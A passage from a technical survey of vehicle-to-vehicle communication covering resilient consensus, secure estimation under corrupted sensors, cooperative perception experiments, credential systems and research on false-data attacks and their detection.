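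Vehicles in traffic may not form such networks. *Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) notes that these conditions may be hard to satisfy in practice. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) describes the demanding condition as a trade-off for an algorithm simple enough to compute. Yuan and Ishii (2022) showed in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* that relaying values over several hops reduces the number of connections required.

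More connections do not help when the extreme value is the true one. Suppose five connected cars estimate the probability that something blocks the road, and F is 1. One car sees an obstacle and starts at 1, while the others see nothing and start at 0. The other four discard the 1 as extreme and stay at 0. The car that sees the obstacle discards one zero and averages its own value with the remaining three, which gives 0.25, and one round later it is at about 0.06. All five cars are honest and the network is robust enough, but their estimates still converge towards 0, which means a clear road. The four cars that cannot see the obstacle could abstain, but then there would be no other value to check the first car's against.

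### Recovering the true state from corrupted sensors

In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) studied when a computer can work out the true state of a physical system even though an attacker controls some of its sensors. They assumed that the state changes according to a known linear rule and that the sensors are free of noise. The attacker can make up to q of the p sensors report anything, but cannot switch to different sensors over time.

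Let x be the initial state, A the matrix that advances it by one step, and C the matrix that converts a state into sensor readings. Without an attack, the readings after t steps are CAᵗx. The computer can always recover x from T steps of readings if and only if, for every nonzero z,

more than 2q sensors have a nonzero entry in at least one of Cz, CAz, …, CAᵀ⁻¹z

Here z is the difference between two possible states. The condition therefore means that any two states must produce different readings on more than 2q sensors.

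Suppose only two sensors can detect whether a lane is blocked, and an attacker may control one of them. If one reports "blocked" and the other "clear", the computer cannot tell which report is false. With a third such sensor, it can accept the majority report, because at most one is false. In general, if an attacker may control q of p sensors, the computer can recover the true state only if any two possible states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. Readings can differ on at most p sensors, so 2q must be less than p, and recovery fails once the attacker can control half the sensors or more.

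The computer can tolerate one sensor that gives false readings if it has three in total, whereas the generals' problem with unsigned messages needs four participants. Three are enough because the computer receives every reading itself and does not have to agree with anyone else.

Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all pairs of A and C reach the maximum, tolerating any number of corrupted sensors below half. The exceptions include the situation that matters most for V2V, in which a building hides a road from a sensor. The corresponding entries of C are then exactly zero, which almost never happens in matrices chosen at random. If fifty cars share data but only one can see behind a warehouse, a change there appears only in that car's readings. To tolerate q corrupted sensors, the change would have to appear in the readings of more than 2q cars, so the group cannot tolerate even one.

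Waiting can help if the hidden object comes into other cars' view. But at the blind crossing in the earlier example, the two cars come into each other's view too late to stop.

Vehicles also have no central computer that receives every reading directly. Mitra and Sundaram (2018), in *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Observers for LTI Systems*, studied networks in which each participant estimates the whole state from its own readings and its neighbours' messages. In one example, three sensors can detect a change, but participants on the far side of the network learn of it only through four relays. An attacker can control two of these relays without any honest participant having more than one compromised neighbour. If two relays pass on one version and two pass on another, participants on the far side cannot tell which pair is lying. Mitra and Sundaram proved that no deterministic algorithm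 can solve this problem if participants share a clock and use only past and present data, so the network needs spare routes as well as spare sensors.

### The single-witness problem

These methods protect against false observations only by comparing several views of the same thing, but a V2V report is most valuable where only the sender has a view.

Requiring confirmation would remove much of the coverage that makes cooperative perception attractive when few vehicles have it. In the earlier example with six viewers and 30 per cent adoption, the chance of at least one report is 88 per cent, but the chance of at least three, the number needed to outvote one liar, is 26 per cent. At 10 per cent adoption, it falls to 2 per cent.

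AI agents can sometimes avoid this problem by checking an answer themselves. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapted the discard rule to language models, and *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported success with far more than a third of agents faulty. However, both used questions that each agent could attempt alone. An agent that cannot open a log file cannot check a report of the file's contents this way.

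A receiver can still estimate how much risk remains after a report that it cannot check. Suppose a car is approaching the blind crossing, and a van parked at the corner is the only vehicle that can see the side road. There is a 5 per cent chance of an obstacle, in this case another car about to cross. The van's sensors detect an obstacle 95 per cent of the time and give a false alarm 1 per cent of the time when there is none. If the van honestly reports "clear", the remaining risk is

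(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.27 per cent

Now suppose a fault makes the van invert 5 per cent of its reports at random. When there is an obstacle, it then reports "clear" with probability 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. When there is none, it does so with probability 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.941. The remaining risk is

(0.05 × 0.095) / (0.05 × 0.095 + 0.95 × 0.941) ≈ 0.53 per cent

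The risk has doubled, but it is still only about a tenth of what it was before the report. The report is still useful when random errors occur at this rate.

A sender that chooses when to lie can do much more damage. If the van conceals every obstacle it detects, it reports "clear" every time, so its reports contain no information and the risk stays at 5 per cent. Yet its reports are correct slightly more often than those of the van with random errors, because the road is usually clear.

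| Sender | Risk that remains after "clear" | Needless warnings per 1,000 approaches | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.27% | 10 | 99% |
| Inverts 5% of reports at random | 0.53% | 56 | 94% |
| Conceals every obstacle | 5% | 0 | 95% |

A good overall record is weak evidence that the next report is true, because an attacker can report honestly a thousand times and then lie once to a particular victim.

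A vehicle that lies often can still look trustworthy if its reports are averaged. If it reports 20 objects at a time and always lies about the same one, 95 per cent of its reports are true, however long others watch it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, call this cross-object evidence dilution. Their remedy keeps a separate trust score for each suspicious combination of sender and object, and caps the sender's overall trust at the lowest of these scores.

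This check also depends on other witnesses. Liu and colleagues calculate q, the probability that the object is real, based on evidence from everyone except the sender being checked. They weight the evidence for or against that sender in proportion to |2q − 1|. If nobody else has seen the place, q stays at one half and the weight is zero, so a single-witness report has no effect on its sender's score.

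### Several reports of one observation

Several matching reports may look like confirmation even when they all come from one source. Suppose five cars relay the van's "clear" report and the receiver treats these as five independent observations. Each honest "clear" report multiplies the odds of an obstacle by 0.05/0.99, or about one-twentieth. Applying this factor five times to the original odds of 1 to 19 gives a risk of about one in 58 million. But the relays add no new observations, so the factor applies only once and the true risk is 0.27 per cent, or about one in 380.

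Provenance, the record of who first observed something and how the report travelled, prevents this mistake. In the signed version of the generals' problem, each lieutenant adds his signature to the order he passes on, so recipients can trace every copy to the commander. This record is lost if a vehicle merges the van's report into its picture of the road and broadcasts the result as its own.

Separate observations can also share a cause of error. Suppose five cars each look at the road themselves, but all use detection software that misses the same 2 per cent of obstacles. Their "clear" reports cannot reduce the risk of an obstacle below about 0.1 per cent, however many more cars with that software agree.

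Often a receiver cannot tell how far two estimates depend on each other. Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997, is a cautious way to combine them. Let a and b be two estimates of a car's position, with covariance matrices P and Q that describe their uncertainty in each direction. The combined estimate r and its covariance R are

R⁻¹ = ωP⁻¹ + (1 − ω)Q⁻¹

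r = R(ωP⁻¹a + (1 − ω)Q⁻¹b)

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the receiver usually chooses it to make R as small as possible. The standard formula for independent estimates adds P⁻¹ and Q⁻¹ without weights.

If a receiver combines five copies of an estimate with a variance of 1 square metre, the standard formula gives a variance of 0.2. Covariance intersection correctly leaves it at 1. It can still improve precision by combining estimates that are precise in different directions. If one estimate has a variance of 1 along the road and 9 across it, and the other has the reverse, equal weights give a combined variance of 1.8 in both directions. If the two estimates were independent, the standard formula would correctly give 0.9, so covariance intersection loses some precision in that case.

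Covariance intersection never understates the uncertainty of the combined estimate as long as each sender states its own uncertainty correctly, but it doesn't protect against a sender that lies about its uncertainty. For a single quantity such as distance along a lane, minimizing the combined variance means using only the estimate with the smallest stated variance, so an attacker could control the result by claiming to be the most precise.

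### Letting reports add caution but never remove it

A receiver that cannot check a report can still limit the report's effect. One rule is that an unverified report can make the receiver more cautious but never less. A car following this rule first decides how fast it would drive without a radio, and a report can then make it slow down or stop but not go faster than that.

Under this rule, a false "clear" report cannot leave the car in more danger than if it had no radio. Even with the van that conceals every obstacle, the risk stays at its original 5 per cent. This holds only if the car or driver keeps to the original level of caution. A driver who gets used to warnings may start to treat silence as a sign that the road is clear, and so become less careful without receiving any report.

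False warnings can still cause harm. Per 1,000 approaches, an honest van would cause about 10 needless stops, a van with random errors would cause 56, and an attacker that always reports an obstacle would cause 950. Sudden braking can also cause a rear-end collision, and in the *VAST* simulations slowing down sometimes put a car in another vehicle's path. Responding more gently to unverified warnings would reduce this danger but leave less margin when a warning is true.

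False warnings are easier to expose than false "clear" reports. If a car is warned of an obstacle at a crossing but finds the crossing empty, it can report the sender for misbehaviour detection, although the obstacle may have moved away. A false "clear" report can be exposed only when there is an obstacle, and then perhaps only by a crash.

The rule also loses some of the benefit of true reports. Suppose the car normally slows at the crossing from 15 to 7.3 metres per second, as in the earlier example. If it brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s², it loses about two seconds each time. An honest van would report "clear" on 943 of every 1,000 approaches, so trusting it would save about 31 minutes. But on two or three of those approaches, the car would reach an obstacle at full speed. If it crashed each time, trusting the van would be worthwhile only if a crash were less bad than a 13-minute delay.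 With these figures, the car should follow the rule and ignore a "clear" report from a single witness, even an honest one.

Several independent reports could change this. If a crash is as bad as 1,000 hours of delay, the car should keep its speed only when the risk is below about one in 1.8 million. Four "clear" reports would bring the risk that low if they were honest and independent, but not if all four relayed the van's report.

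How much benefit is lost under the rule depends on how a message is used. The rule still allows the three warnings that Harding and colleagues thought no onboard sensor could replicate, because they all add caution. These warnings help drivers who would otherwise have kept going, but they add little for a car that already slows enough to stop for anything. A car that keeps a short gap in a line, however, relies on messages to justify being less cautious. Its radar can check what the car directly ahead reports, but not what cars farther ahead report, so the rule would forbid the 9-metre gap in the earlier example. It would also forbid overtaking based on an unverified report that the opposite lane is clear.

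The rule works only if there is an action that is safe whether or not the report is true. Slowing down on a road is usually safe either way, but stopping on a railway crossing is not. In the online shop, the release agent could halt a new version whenever the log agent reports failed payments, and still run its own tests when the log agent reports none. But if the new version fixes a security flaw, a false report that halts it leaves customers exposed, so neither halting nor releasing is clearly the cautious choice.

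## Experiments with vehicles that share accurate data

Engineers have tested accurate V2V messages on highways, on test tracks and in driving simulators. These experiments include problems that the equations in the previous sections left out, such as slow controllers, badly timed alerts and driving software that makes poor use of correct information.

### Cruise control with and without radio

Adaptive cruise control measures the distance to the car ahead and adjusts speed to keep a set time gap. In *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control in Real Traffic Situations*, Milanés, Shladover and colleagues (2014) compared a factory-fitted system, which relied on lidar, with a cooperative system that added radio messages from the lead car and the car ahead. They drove four Infiniti sedans in a line on a public highway. The messages included the target speed of the car ahead, so a follower learned of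 a speed change before the car ahead had completed it.

A computer varied the leader's speed between 25.5 and 29.5 metres per second, then braked the car at 0.1 g, or about 1 m/s². With the factory system at its shortest setting, a gap of 1.1 seconds, the fourth car was still accelerating when the leader began to brake. It then braked at 0.3 g, three times as hard as the leader. With radio and a gap of 0.6 seconds, the fourth car braked more gently than the leader.

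A test with two cars would not have shown this problem. In *Modeling cooperative and autonomous adaptive cruise control dynamic responses using experimental data*, Milanés and Shladover (2014) reported that a single follower with the factory system mostly kept its time gap to within a tenth of a second. But in the model they fitted to the four-car data, the third car began to respond 2.2 seconds after the leader changed speed, and the fourth car began to respond after 5 seconds.

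The researchers used the results to simulate longer lines. Without radio, when the leader slowed from 30 to 26 metres per second, the fifth car slowed to 20, and they expected a tenth car to stop. Ten cars with radio followed the same speed changes without amplifying them. In a mixed line, two cars using the factory system amplified the leader's changes, and the seven cooperative cars behind them damped the oscillations.

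The tests support the theory that radio allows shorter gaps, but they don't isolate radio's effect, because the two systems also used different controllers. In theory, a gap of 1.1 seconds can be stable without radio if the actuation lag is below 0.55 seconds. Milanés and Shladover attributed the instability to delays in processing sensor data and in the car's response, so a faster lidar-based system might have done better. The conditions were also mild, since the radios lost hardly any messages and the cars' software limited braking to 0.28 g, far less than in an emergency stop.

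The cooperative cars still needed their lidar. In another test, a car without a radio merged into the line and left the follower a 0.42-second gap. The lidar detected the new car, and the follower braked to restore its gap.

### Intersection warnings on a test track

Howe, Xu and colleagues tested intersection warnings in a Freightliner truck for NHTSA (*Commercial Connected-Vehicle Test Procedure Development and Test Results*, 2016). The truck and a Honda minivan approached a crossing at right angles, and the minivan broadcast its position and motion. When both travelled at 25 miles an hour (40 km/h), the truck's highest-level alert came on average 81 metres, or 7.4 seconds, before the crossing. At 45 miles an hour, it came 163 metres before.

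That left plenty of room to stop. At 40 km/h, a truck that brakes at 4 m/s² after a reaction time of 1.5 seconds needs about 32 metres. But the alert came so early that it would also sound for drivers who were about to stop anyway. Howe and colleagues cited an earlier study in which car drivers approaching stop signs began to brake about 50 metres from the intersection, on roads with a higher speed limit. According to that study, drivers may regard a warning as a false alarm if it comes before they would normally brake.

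The system made other mistakes. In one run it gave its highest-level alert even though the minivan would have reached the crossing three seconds after the truck. Alerts continued after the driver had slowed enough to remove the danger, and also appeared while the truck was standing still at the crossing with its parking brake off. When one vehicle drove over a bridge and the other passed beneath it, the system warned of a collision.

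The equipment was a prototype, and Howe and colleagues ran many of the tests only four or five times, mainly to develop the test procedures. Except at the bridge, the truck generally tracked the approaching vehicle correctly. The main weakness was how it decided when to warn, which more accurate messages would not have fixed.

An automated car can respond to a report without alerting a driver. *CooperDrive* (2026) tested this with real vehicles at blind intersections, where a second vehicle detected a hidden car and shared its observations with an automated car's planning software. The automated car stopped late and abruptly without these reports. Sharing them more than tripled the minimum time to collision and reduced the braking needed to avoid a crash to a fifth. These figures measure the safety margin, not crashes prevented.

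### How vehicles combine their observations

In this kind of cooperative perception, the receiving vehicle has to convert each observation to its own coordinates, correct for elapsed time, and combine it with what its own sensors detect.

If an object is at p in the sender's coordinates, its position in the receiver's coordinates is

q = R(θ)p + s

where s is the sender's position relative to the receiver, θ is the angle between their headings, and R(θ) rotates p by that angle. Suppose a van is 30 metres ahead of a car and 5 metres to its right, facing left across the car's path. If the van detects a cyclist 10 metres in front of it, the cyclist is 30 metres ahead of the car and 5 metres to the left.

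An error in s shifts every reported object by the same amount, but an error in θ shifts objects more the farther they are from the sender. For example, a heading error of 0.6 degrees moves an object 50 metres away by about half a metre.

Delay also makes moving objects appear in the wrong place. The receiver can correct a finished detection by projecting the object's position forward in time, as it does with a basic safety message. Raw lidar points are harder to correct because the receiver must first work out which points belong to moving objects.

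The last step depends on what the sender transmitted. With raw data, the receiver adds the sender's lidar points to its own and runs its detection software on the combined scene. Learned features form a grid of the road seen from above, and the receiver lines up the sender's grid with its own and merges them cell by cell. A method called F-Cooper keeps the largest value in each cell, while V2X-ViT learns how much weight to give each contribution. With detected objects, the receiver compares the boxes drawn around them and treats boxes that are close together as the same object.

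A lidar that records 100,000 points per sweep, at 16 bytes per point and ten sweeps a second, produces 16 megabytes of raw data a second. By contrast, *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (2026) measured about 3.5 kilobytes a second for sharing detected objects in data from real roads. Tracks, which link detections of the same object over time, took 4.1 kilobytes a second, and predictions of where objects would go took 40 kilobytes. Sharing detections or tracks improved accuracy, but sharing predictions added little.

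Vehicles can also send their observations as text. In *LangCoop* (2025), simulated cars exchanged messages of under 2 kilobytes. This took 96 per cent less bandwidth than sending images, and the cars drove about as well.

### Accuracy on recorded scenes

Researchers usually measure detection accuracy on recorded scenes in which the true position of each object is known. They compare each predicted box with the true one by dividing the area where the boxes overlap by the total area they cover. A detection commonly counts as correct if this ratio exceeds 0.5. For a car 4 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, a box of the right size fails the test if it is 1.4 metres too far forward or 0.7 metres too far to one side.

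Average precision combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects that the system finds. A perfect system scores 100 per cent.

*When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* tested six sharing methods on OPV2V, an older simulated dataset. Average precision ranged from 87 to 96 per cent when all vehicles used lidar, and from 49 to 73 per cent when all used cameras. In both cases, sharing gave better results than a single vehicle with the same type of sensor. When some vehicles had lidar and others had cameras, only some methods outperformed a single vehicle with lidar.

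Real roads are harder for these systems. *UrbanIng-V2X* (2025) trained systems on data from two intersections and tested them at a third. The table gives average precision in per cent at the 0.5 overlap threshold.

| Road user | One vehicle alone | Raw data shared | Features shared (F-Cooper) | Detected objects shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and similar vehicles | 40.9 | 41.1 | 46.7 | 24.6 |
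| Heavy vehicles | 17.6 | 24.8 | 24.0 | 6.9 |
| Two-wheelers | 13.8 | 21.6 | 23.2 | 12.1 |
| Pedestrians | 0.7 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.8 |

Sharing features improved detection of every type of road user, while sharing detected objects worsened it for all except pedestrians, whom no system detected reliably. *UrbanIng-V2X* attributes these poor results to the difficulty of matching lists of objects from different senders. *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* obtained better results with the same type of message, but it combined data from one vehicle with data from roadside sensors and evaluated only cars. The low scores for pedestrians weaken the example of the bus that reports a child stepping into the road, since the bus may well fail to detect the child.

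*When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* compared cooperative perception of objects up to 30 metres from the receiving vehicle, from 30 to 50 metres, and from 50 to 100 metres. The number of errors rose with distance, whether the partner was another vehicle or a roadside unit. A vehicle's own sensors are also weaker at longer distances.

Average precision doesn't distinguish dangerous errors from harmless ones. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) tests for errors that could mislead the receiving car, such as placing an obstacle farther away than it is. Two systems with equal average precision could differ on this measure.

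### When positions are wrong or messages are late

*When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* tested the effects of position errors and delay on driving software that controlled a simulated car. Roadside units sent the car their observations. The reported collision rates match whole numbers of crashes on 19 routes. Without shared data, the car crashed on 7 of them.

| What the roadside units sent | Routes with a collision, normal conditions | Messages 0.5 to 1 second late | Errors in position and heading |
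|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Features, F-Cooper | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Features, V2X-ViT | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Detected objects | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Under normal conditions, all four methods did slightly better than the car alone. With errors or delay, three of them did worse than the car alone in at least one condition. The differences were only one or two routes, too few to establish which method is safest, but they show that a car can crash on more routes with honestly shared data than without it.

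The position and heading errors were small, at most 0.6 metres along each axis and 0.6 degrees. NHTSA's proposed standard allowed position errors of up to 1.5 metres, which are acceptable for many warnings based on state sharing but may be too large for cooperative perception. The delays were several times the 150 milliseconds that NHTSA allowed for the age of data in a basic safety message. Vehicles that met that limit would probably have less trouble with delay than these results suggest.

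In one simulation, a late message caused the car to fail to detect a vehicle crossing an intersection. In another, a position error made the car misplace a hidden pedestrian and brake too late. The car sometimes located an object correctly on its own, then misplaced it after using the shared data. When the roadside unit's position was wrong, each additional error of this kind was associated with 17 per cent higher odds of a driving violation, which included collisions, leaving the road and failing to finish the route.

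*V2U4Real* (2026) found a similar problem in real-world data when it combined observations from a car and a drone. The combined bounding boxes were often misaligned with the real objects, mainly because of errors in the estimated positions of the car and the drone, which move differently. The systems also missed objects that looked very different from the ground and from above.

Differences in equipment cause further losses. In the OPV2V tests, mixing lidar and cameras reduced F-Cooper's average precision from 87 to 68 per cent, while V2X-ViT's fell only from 96 to 89. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes software adapters that let vehicles with different neural networks convert their features to a common format. Sharing detected objects avoids this conversion, but the *UrbanIng-V2X* results show that matching the objects can also be a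 serious problem.

### From better detection to fewer collisions

*Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that benefits such as braking in time for a hidden pedestrian can be measured only in a closed-loop simulation, where the software steers and brakes and other road users react. A recorded scene cannot show whether a report would have prevented a crash, because the software's actions cannot change the recording.

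Closed-loop tests have had mixed results. *MDrive*, a benchmark by Coscoy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), tests several connected vehicles at once. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* reports that, in these tests, sharing observations does not always improve driving and negotiation between vehicles can worsen performance in dense traffic.

*CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems on 85 simulated routes with roadside units. Each system's driving score combines how much of each route the car completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions.

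| System | Vehicle collisions per km | Pedestrian collisions per km | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDriving, no sharing | 11.54 | 3.99 | 55.8 |
| CoDriving, raw data shared | 12.25 | 3.88 | 56.7 |
| CoDriving, features shared | 9.11 | 4.21 | 59.1 |
| CoDriving, detected objects shared | 8.15 | 2.85 | 63.2 |
| TCP, no sharing | 2.88 | 2.71 | 66.7 |
| CoSel, no sharing or safety check | 2.39 | 5.12 | 57.6 |
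| CoSel, with both | 1.45 | 3.04 | 70.7 |

Some forms of sharing helped CoDriving, but sharing raw data slightly increased its collisions with vehicles, and sharing features slightly increased its collisions with pedestrians. TCP, which used only the car's own sensors, scored higher than every version of CoDriving. TCP's collision rates were low partly because it became blocked or ran out of time on 41 of the 85 routes, compared with 18 for CoSel. Each system drove the routes only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

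The training data may help explain CoDriving's modest gains. Such systems learn to drive by imitating an expert. In the data Li and colleagues examined, the expert braked 7,158 times, and the car's own sensors could detect the cause in 97.7 per cent of cases. The cause was never a road user ahead that only a roadside unit could observe. A system trained on these examples has little opportunity to learn to brake for a hidden hazard reported by another source.

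CoSel doesn't rely on learning this from the expert. Its planner uses the car's own sensors to propose many possible paths and speeds. A separate model combines the car's detections with reported ones and predicts how each object will move over the next four seconds. CoSel then estimates the probability that each proposal avoids a collision as

P = (1 − e₁c₁)(1 − e₂c₂)…

where eᵢ is the probability that object i exists and cᵢ is the probability that it would get in the way. If a roadside unit reports a pedestrian who is 90 per cent likely to exist and 40 per cent likely to cross the car's path, P is 1 − 0.9 × 0.4, or 64 per cent. CoSel normally requires at least 70 per cent, so it would reject that proposal and choose the most similar one that passes, usually the same path at a lower speed.

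Part of CoSel's improvement came from applying the safety check to the car's own detections alone, which raised the driving score from 57.6 to 62.9. Adding the roadside reports raised it to 70.7. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this 7.8-point gain runs from 0.3 to 15.5 points, so the benefit of sharing could be very small or about twice the measured value.

Sharing helped much more when the car's own sensors failed. Li and colleagues staged 72 short scenarios beside a roadside unit, then repeated them with every pedestrian erased from the car's camera and lidar data. CoSel had a collision in 17 scenarios with normal sensors and in 19 with the pedestrians erased. Without roadside reports, it had a collision in 51 of the scenarios with the pedestrians erased. CoDriving received features from the same roadside unit, but its collisions rose from 19 with normal sensors to 32 with the pedestrians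 erased.

Many of CoSel's remaining collisions were unavoidable. In 11, a pedestrian stepped out from behind an obstruction. In 9 of those, they entered the car's lane about a second after becoming visible, too late for the car to stop. On the 85 longer routes, roadside reports often gave more notice. In 303 episodes, an object reported only by the roadside unit made the planner's choice too risky. The car's own sensors confirmed the danger within six seconds in 73 per cent of these episodes, typically 1.4 seconds after the report. A car moving at 15 metres per second travels 21 metres in that time. In the other 27 per cent, the report may have been wrong, or the danger may have passed before the car could detect it.

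Caution also had a drawback. CoSel had 31 collisions with other road users on the 85 routes, and in 19 of them the other party hit the car from behind or while it was stationary.

Li and colleagues also tested messages between vehicles in a simulation. Of 175 simulated cars, 21 collided with another vehicle when they received no messages from the other connected cars, compared with 8 when they did. The cars reported what they detected, but they also shared their planned movements and agreed on who had priority, so shared observations alone can't explain the whole reduction. The simulation also assumed perfect communication, without the delays and position errors that had cancelled the benefit of sharing in the 19-route experiment.

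## Experiments with false data sent to vehicles

In the 19-route experiment, inaccurate data caused a car to crash on more routes even though no one had falsified it. Researchers have also tested deliberately false data, which may come from an outsider without valid credentials or an insider whose vehicle is properly enrolled in the system. A vehicle with a broken sensor can do similar harm without anyone intending it.

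Signatures let vehicles reject messages from outsiders, but false data still carries a valid signature when an insider lies or a sensor breaks. Receivers therefore need other ways to recognise it.

### What certificates stop

Each vehicle signs its messages with a secret key and attaches a certificate from a trusted authority confirming that the key belongs to an enrolled device. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the system designed for the United States. A receiver verifies the signature before acting on a message, so it ignores radios without a certificate. According to *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026), time stamps and expiry dates also expose genuine messages that an attacker has recorded and resent.

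A permanent certificate would make a car easy to track, so vehicles switch certificates often, for example every five minutes. For 300 million vehicles, the system would issue about 300 billion certificates a year, or 1,000 per vehicle. Separate organisations run different parts of the system, and at least two would have to collude to track a car.

The protection depends on the authorities' own keys. *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System* (2026) lists a validity of one week for a vehicle's certificates but 70 years for the root certificate, on which all the others depend. An attacker who obtained the root key could give any outsider an insider's credentials.

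### How the system is meant to remove bad senders

Misbehaviour detection covers accidental faults as well as attacks. *A Survey on Machine Learning-based Misbehavior Detection Systems* (2022) gives the example of a damaged GPS sensor that reports wrong positions. In the US design, vehicles look for suspicious messages and report them to a central authority, which analyses the reports and decides whose credentials to revoke. Brecht and colleagues left the detection methods to later work.

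Some false messages contradict one another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) tests a detector on VeReMi, a public collection of simulated messages. One kind of attacker in the collection always broadcasts the same position. If such a car also reports a speed of 20 metres per second, after one second its reported position is 20 metres from where that speed would have put it. Another kind adds a fixed offset to its true position, so its messages are consistent, and a receiver needs its own sensors or another witness to notice the error.

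Insiders who first earn trust are harder to catch. *IPEK* (2026) simulates vehicles that earn a good reputation by reporting minor events truthfully, and lie about serious ones. Some of them also falsify the trust ratings meant to expose liars, sending the authority the lowest possible ratings for honest vehicles and the highest for their accomplices.

Once the authority identifies a bad sender, it adds the sender to a revocation list, and vehicles with the list reject that sender's messages. Distributing the list takes time, and *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) called this an unsolved problem. *A Transparent Distributed Ledger-based Certificate Revocation Scheme for VANETs* (2020) describes a passive method then in use, in which the authorities refuse to renew the sender's certificates but do not inform other vehicles. With certificates that last a week, a car driven for an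 hour a day could send about 250,000 more signed messages before its last certificate expired.

Brecht and colleagues assumed that messages would only trigger warnings, not steer or brake the car, so the main risk was that drivers would switch the system off after too many false warnings. They also recognised that an attacker who broke into the credential system could revoke honest devices on a large scale. Most of the experiments below concern systems that act on the data without waiting for a driver.

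### False reports about the sender itself

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, studied I-SIG, a US-sponsored controller that sets traffic lights according to vehicles' messages. In road tests, I-SIG had reduced total delay by 26.6 per cent. In simulation, an attacker with one vehicle and valid credentials could disrupt a whole intersection by falsifying only that vehicle's data, such as its speed and position.

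False reports raised total delay by as much as 68.1 per cent. The connected system had cut delay by 26.6 per cent, so at worst delay was about 23.4 per cent higher than with no connected system (0.734 × 1.681 ≈ 1.234). The system was vulnerable because the roadside computer was too slow to plan far ahead. It planned only two stages of the signal cycle, so the last vehicle due to arrive could determine the plan for more than 100 others.

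Planning five stages ahead largely solved this problem when every vehicle had a radio. When some did not, the controller used the equipped cars to estimate where the others were, and one false report could add a queue of nonexistent cars to that estimate. Chen and colleagues measured the effect in simulations of a real intersection, using traffic they had counted from an hour of video. The table gives the average increase in total delay over three simulated hours.

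| Vehicles with radios | Planning two stages ahead | Planning five stages ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 5% |
| 75% | 62% | 182% |
| 50% | 64% | 193% |
| 25% | 46% | 133% |

The better planner was therefore much more vulnerable while adoption was incomplete, a period that the US Department of Transportation expected to last 25 to 30 years. In one run, queues spilled out of the left-turn lanes and blocked the other traffic. About 22 per cent of the vehicles arriving from that direction then took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute. The attack caused delays but no collisions. The signal hardware enforced minimum and maximum green times regardless of what the messages contained.

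Chen and colleagues recommended more robust algorithms, better roadside computers and checks against roadside sensors. Shen, Wan and colleagues developed the sensor checks in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*. A roadside sensor can monitor the stretch of road where a car is reported to be, so the controller does not have to rely on the sender alone.

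False data can also affect vehicles indirectly, through accurate messages from other vehicles. Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, simulated 76 kinds of attack in traffic of 1,870 vehicles. In one recorded sequence, a vehicle reacted to a false message and then accurately broadcast its changed movement. This broadcast influenced another vehicle, and checking it for accuracy would not have revealed a problem.

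The simulation made such reactions more likely than they would be on a real road. A fifth of all vehicles were attackers, and the 150 vehicles that responded to messages ignored the simulator's usual safe-following rule while doing so.

### Fabricated and erased objects

In cooperative perception, an insider can lie about other objects on the road as well as its own movement. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, tested attacks that add a fake car to the victim's picture of the road or erase a real one. They tested each type of attack in 300 simulated scenes with three to five connected vehicles, one of them the attacker. The car being added or erased was always within 30 metres of the victim.

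| Data the vehicles share | Fake car added | Real car erased |
|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points | 86% | 87% |
| Features | 90% | 99% |
| Detected objects | 99% | 0.3% |

When vehicles shared lists of detected objects, an attacker could almost never erase a car, because any honest vehicle that detected the car still reported it. When vehicles merge raw data or features before detection, the attacker's data can cancel out the evidence from honest vehicles. The test for inserting a fake car was lenient, since it counted any overlap between a detected box and the intended location as success.

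The researchers also recorded eight scenes with three real cars at Mcity, a test track, and replayed the data with attacks added. In one scene, a fake vehicle appeared in 76 per cent of frames over five seconds, and the driving software Apollo stopped a car that had a green light. In another, the attack hid an approaching vehicle from a car pulling out of a parking space, and Apollo registered a collision.

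In the defence developed by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, called CAD, each vehicle shares a map that marks the ground as free, occupied or unknown. If the combined picture contains a car where an honest vehicle has marked free ground, the receiver raises an alarm. They report an overall detection rate of 91.5 per cent with under 3 per cent false alarms, but detection rates of only 81 to 84 per cent when they break the results down by attack type. In the replayed Mcity scenes, the alarm came at least 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking.

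CAD needs at least one honest vehicle with a view of the disputed place, so it cannot solve the single-witness problem. In the simulated scenes, honest vehicles' maps covered 95.6 per cent of the area within 30 metres of the victim. Coverage would be lower with fewer connected vehicles. CAD also performed worse on small objects, with a false-alarm rate about 12 percentage points higher for pedestrians than for cars.

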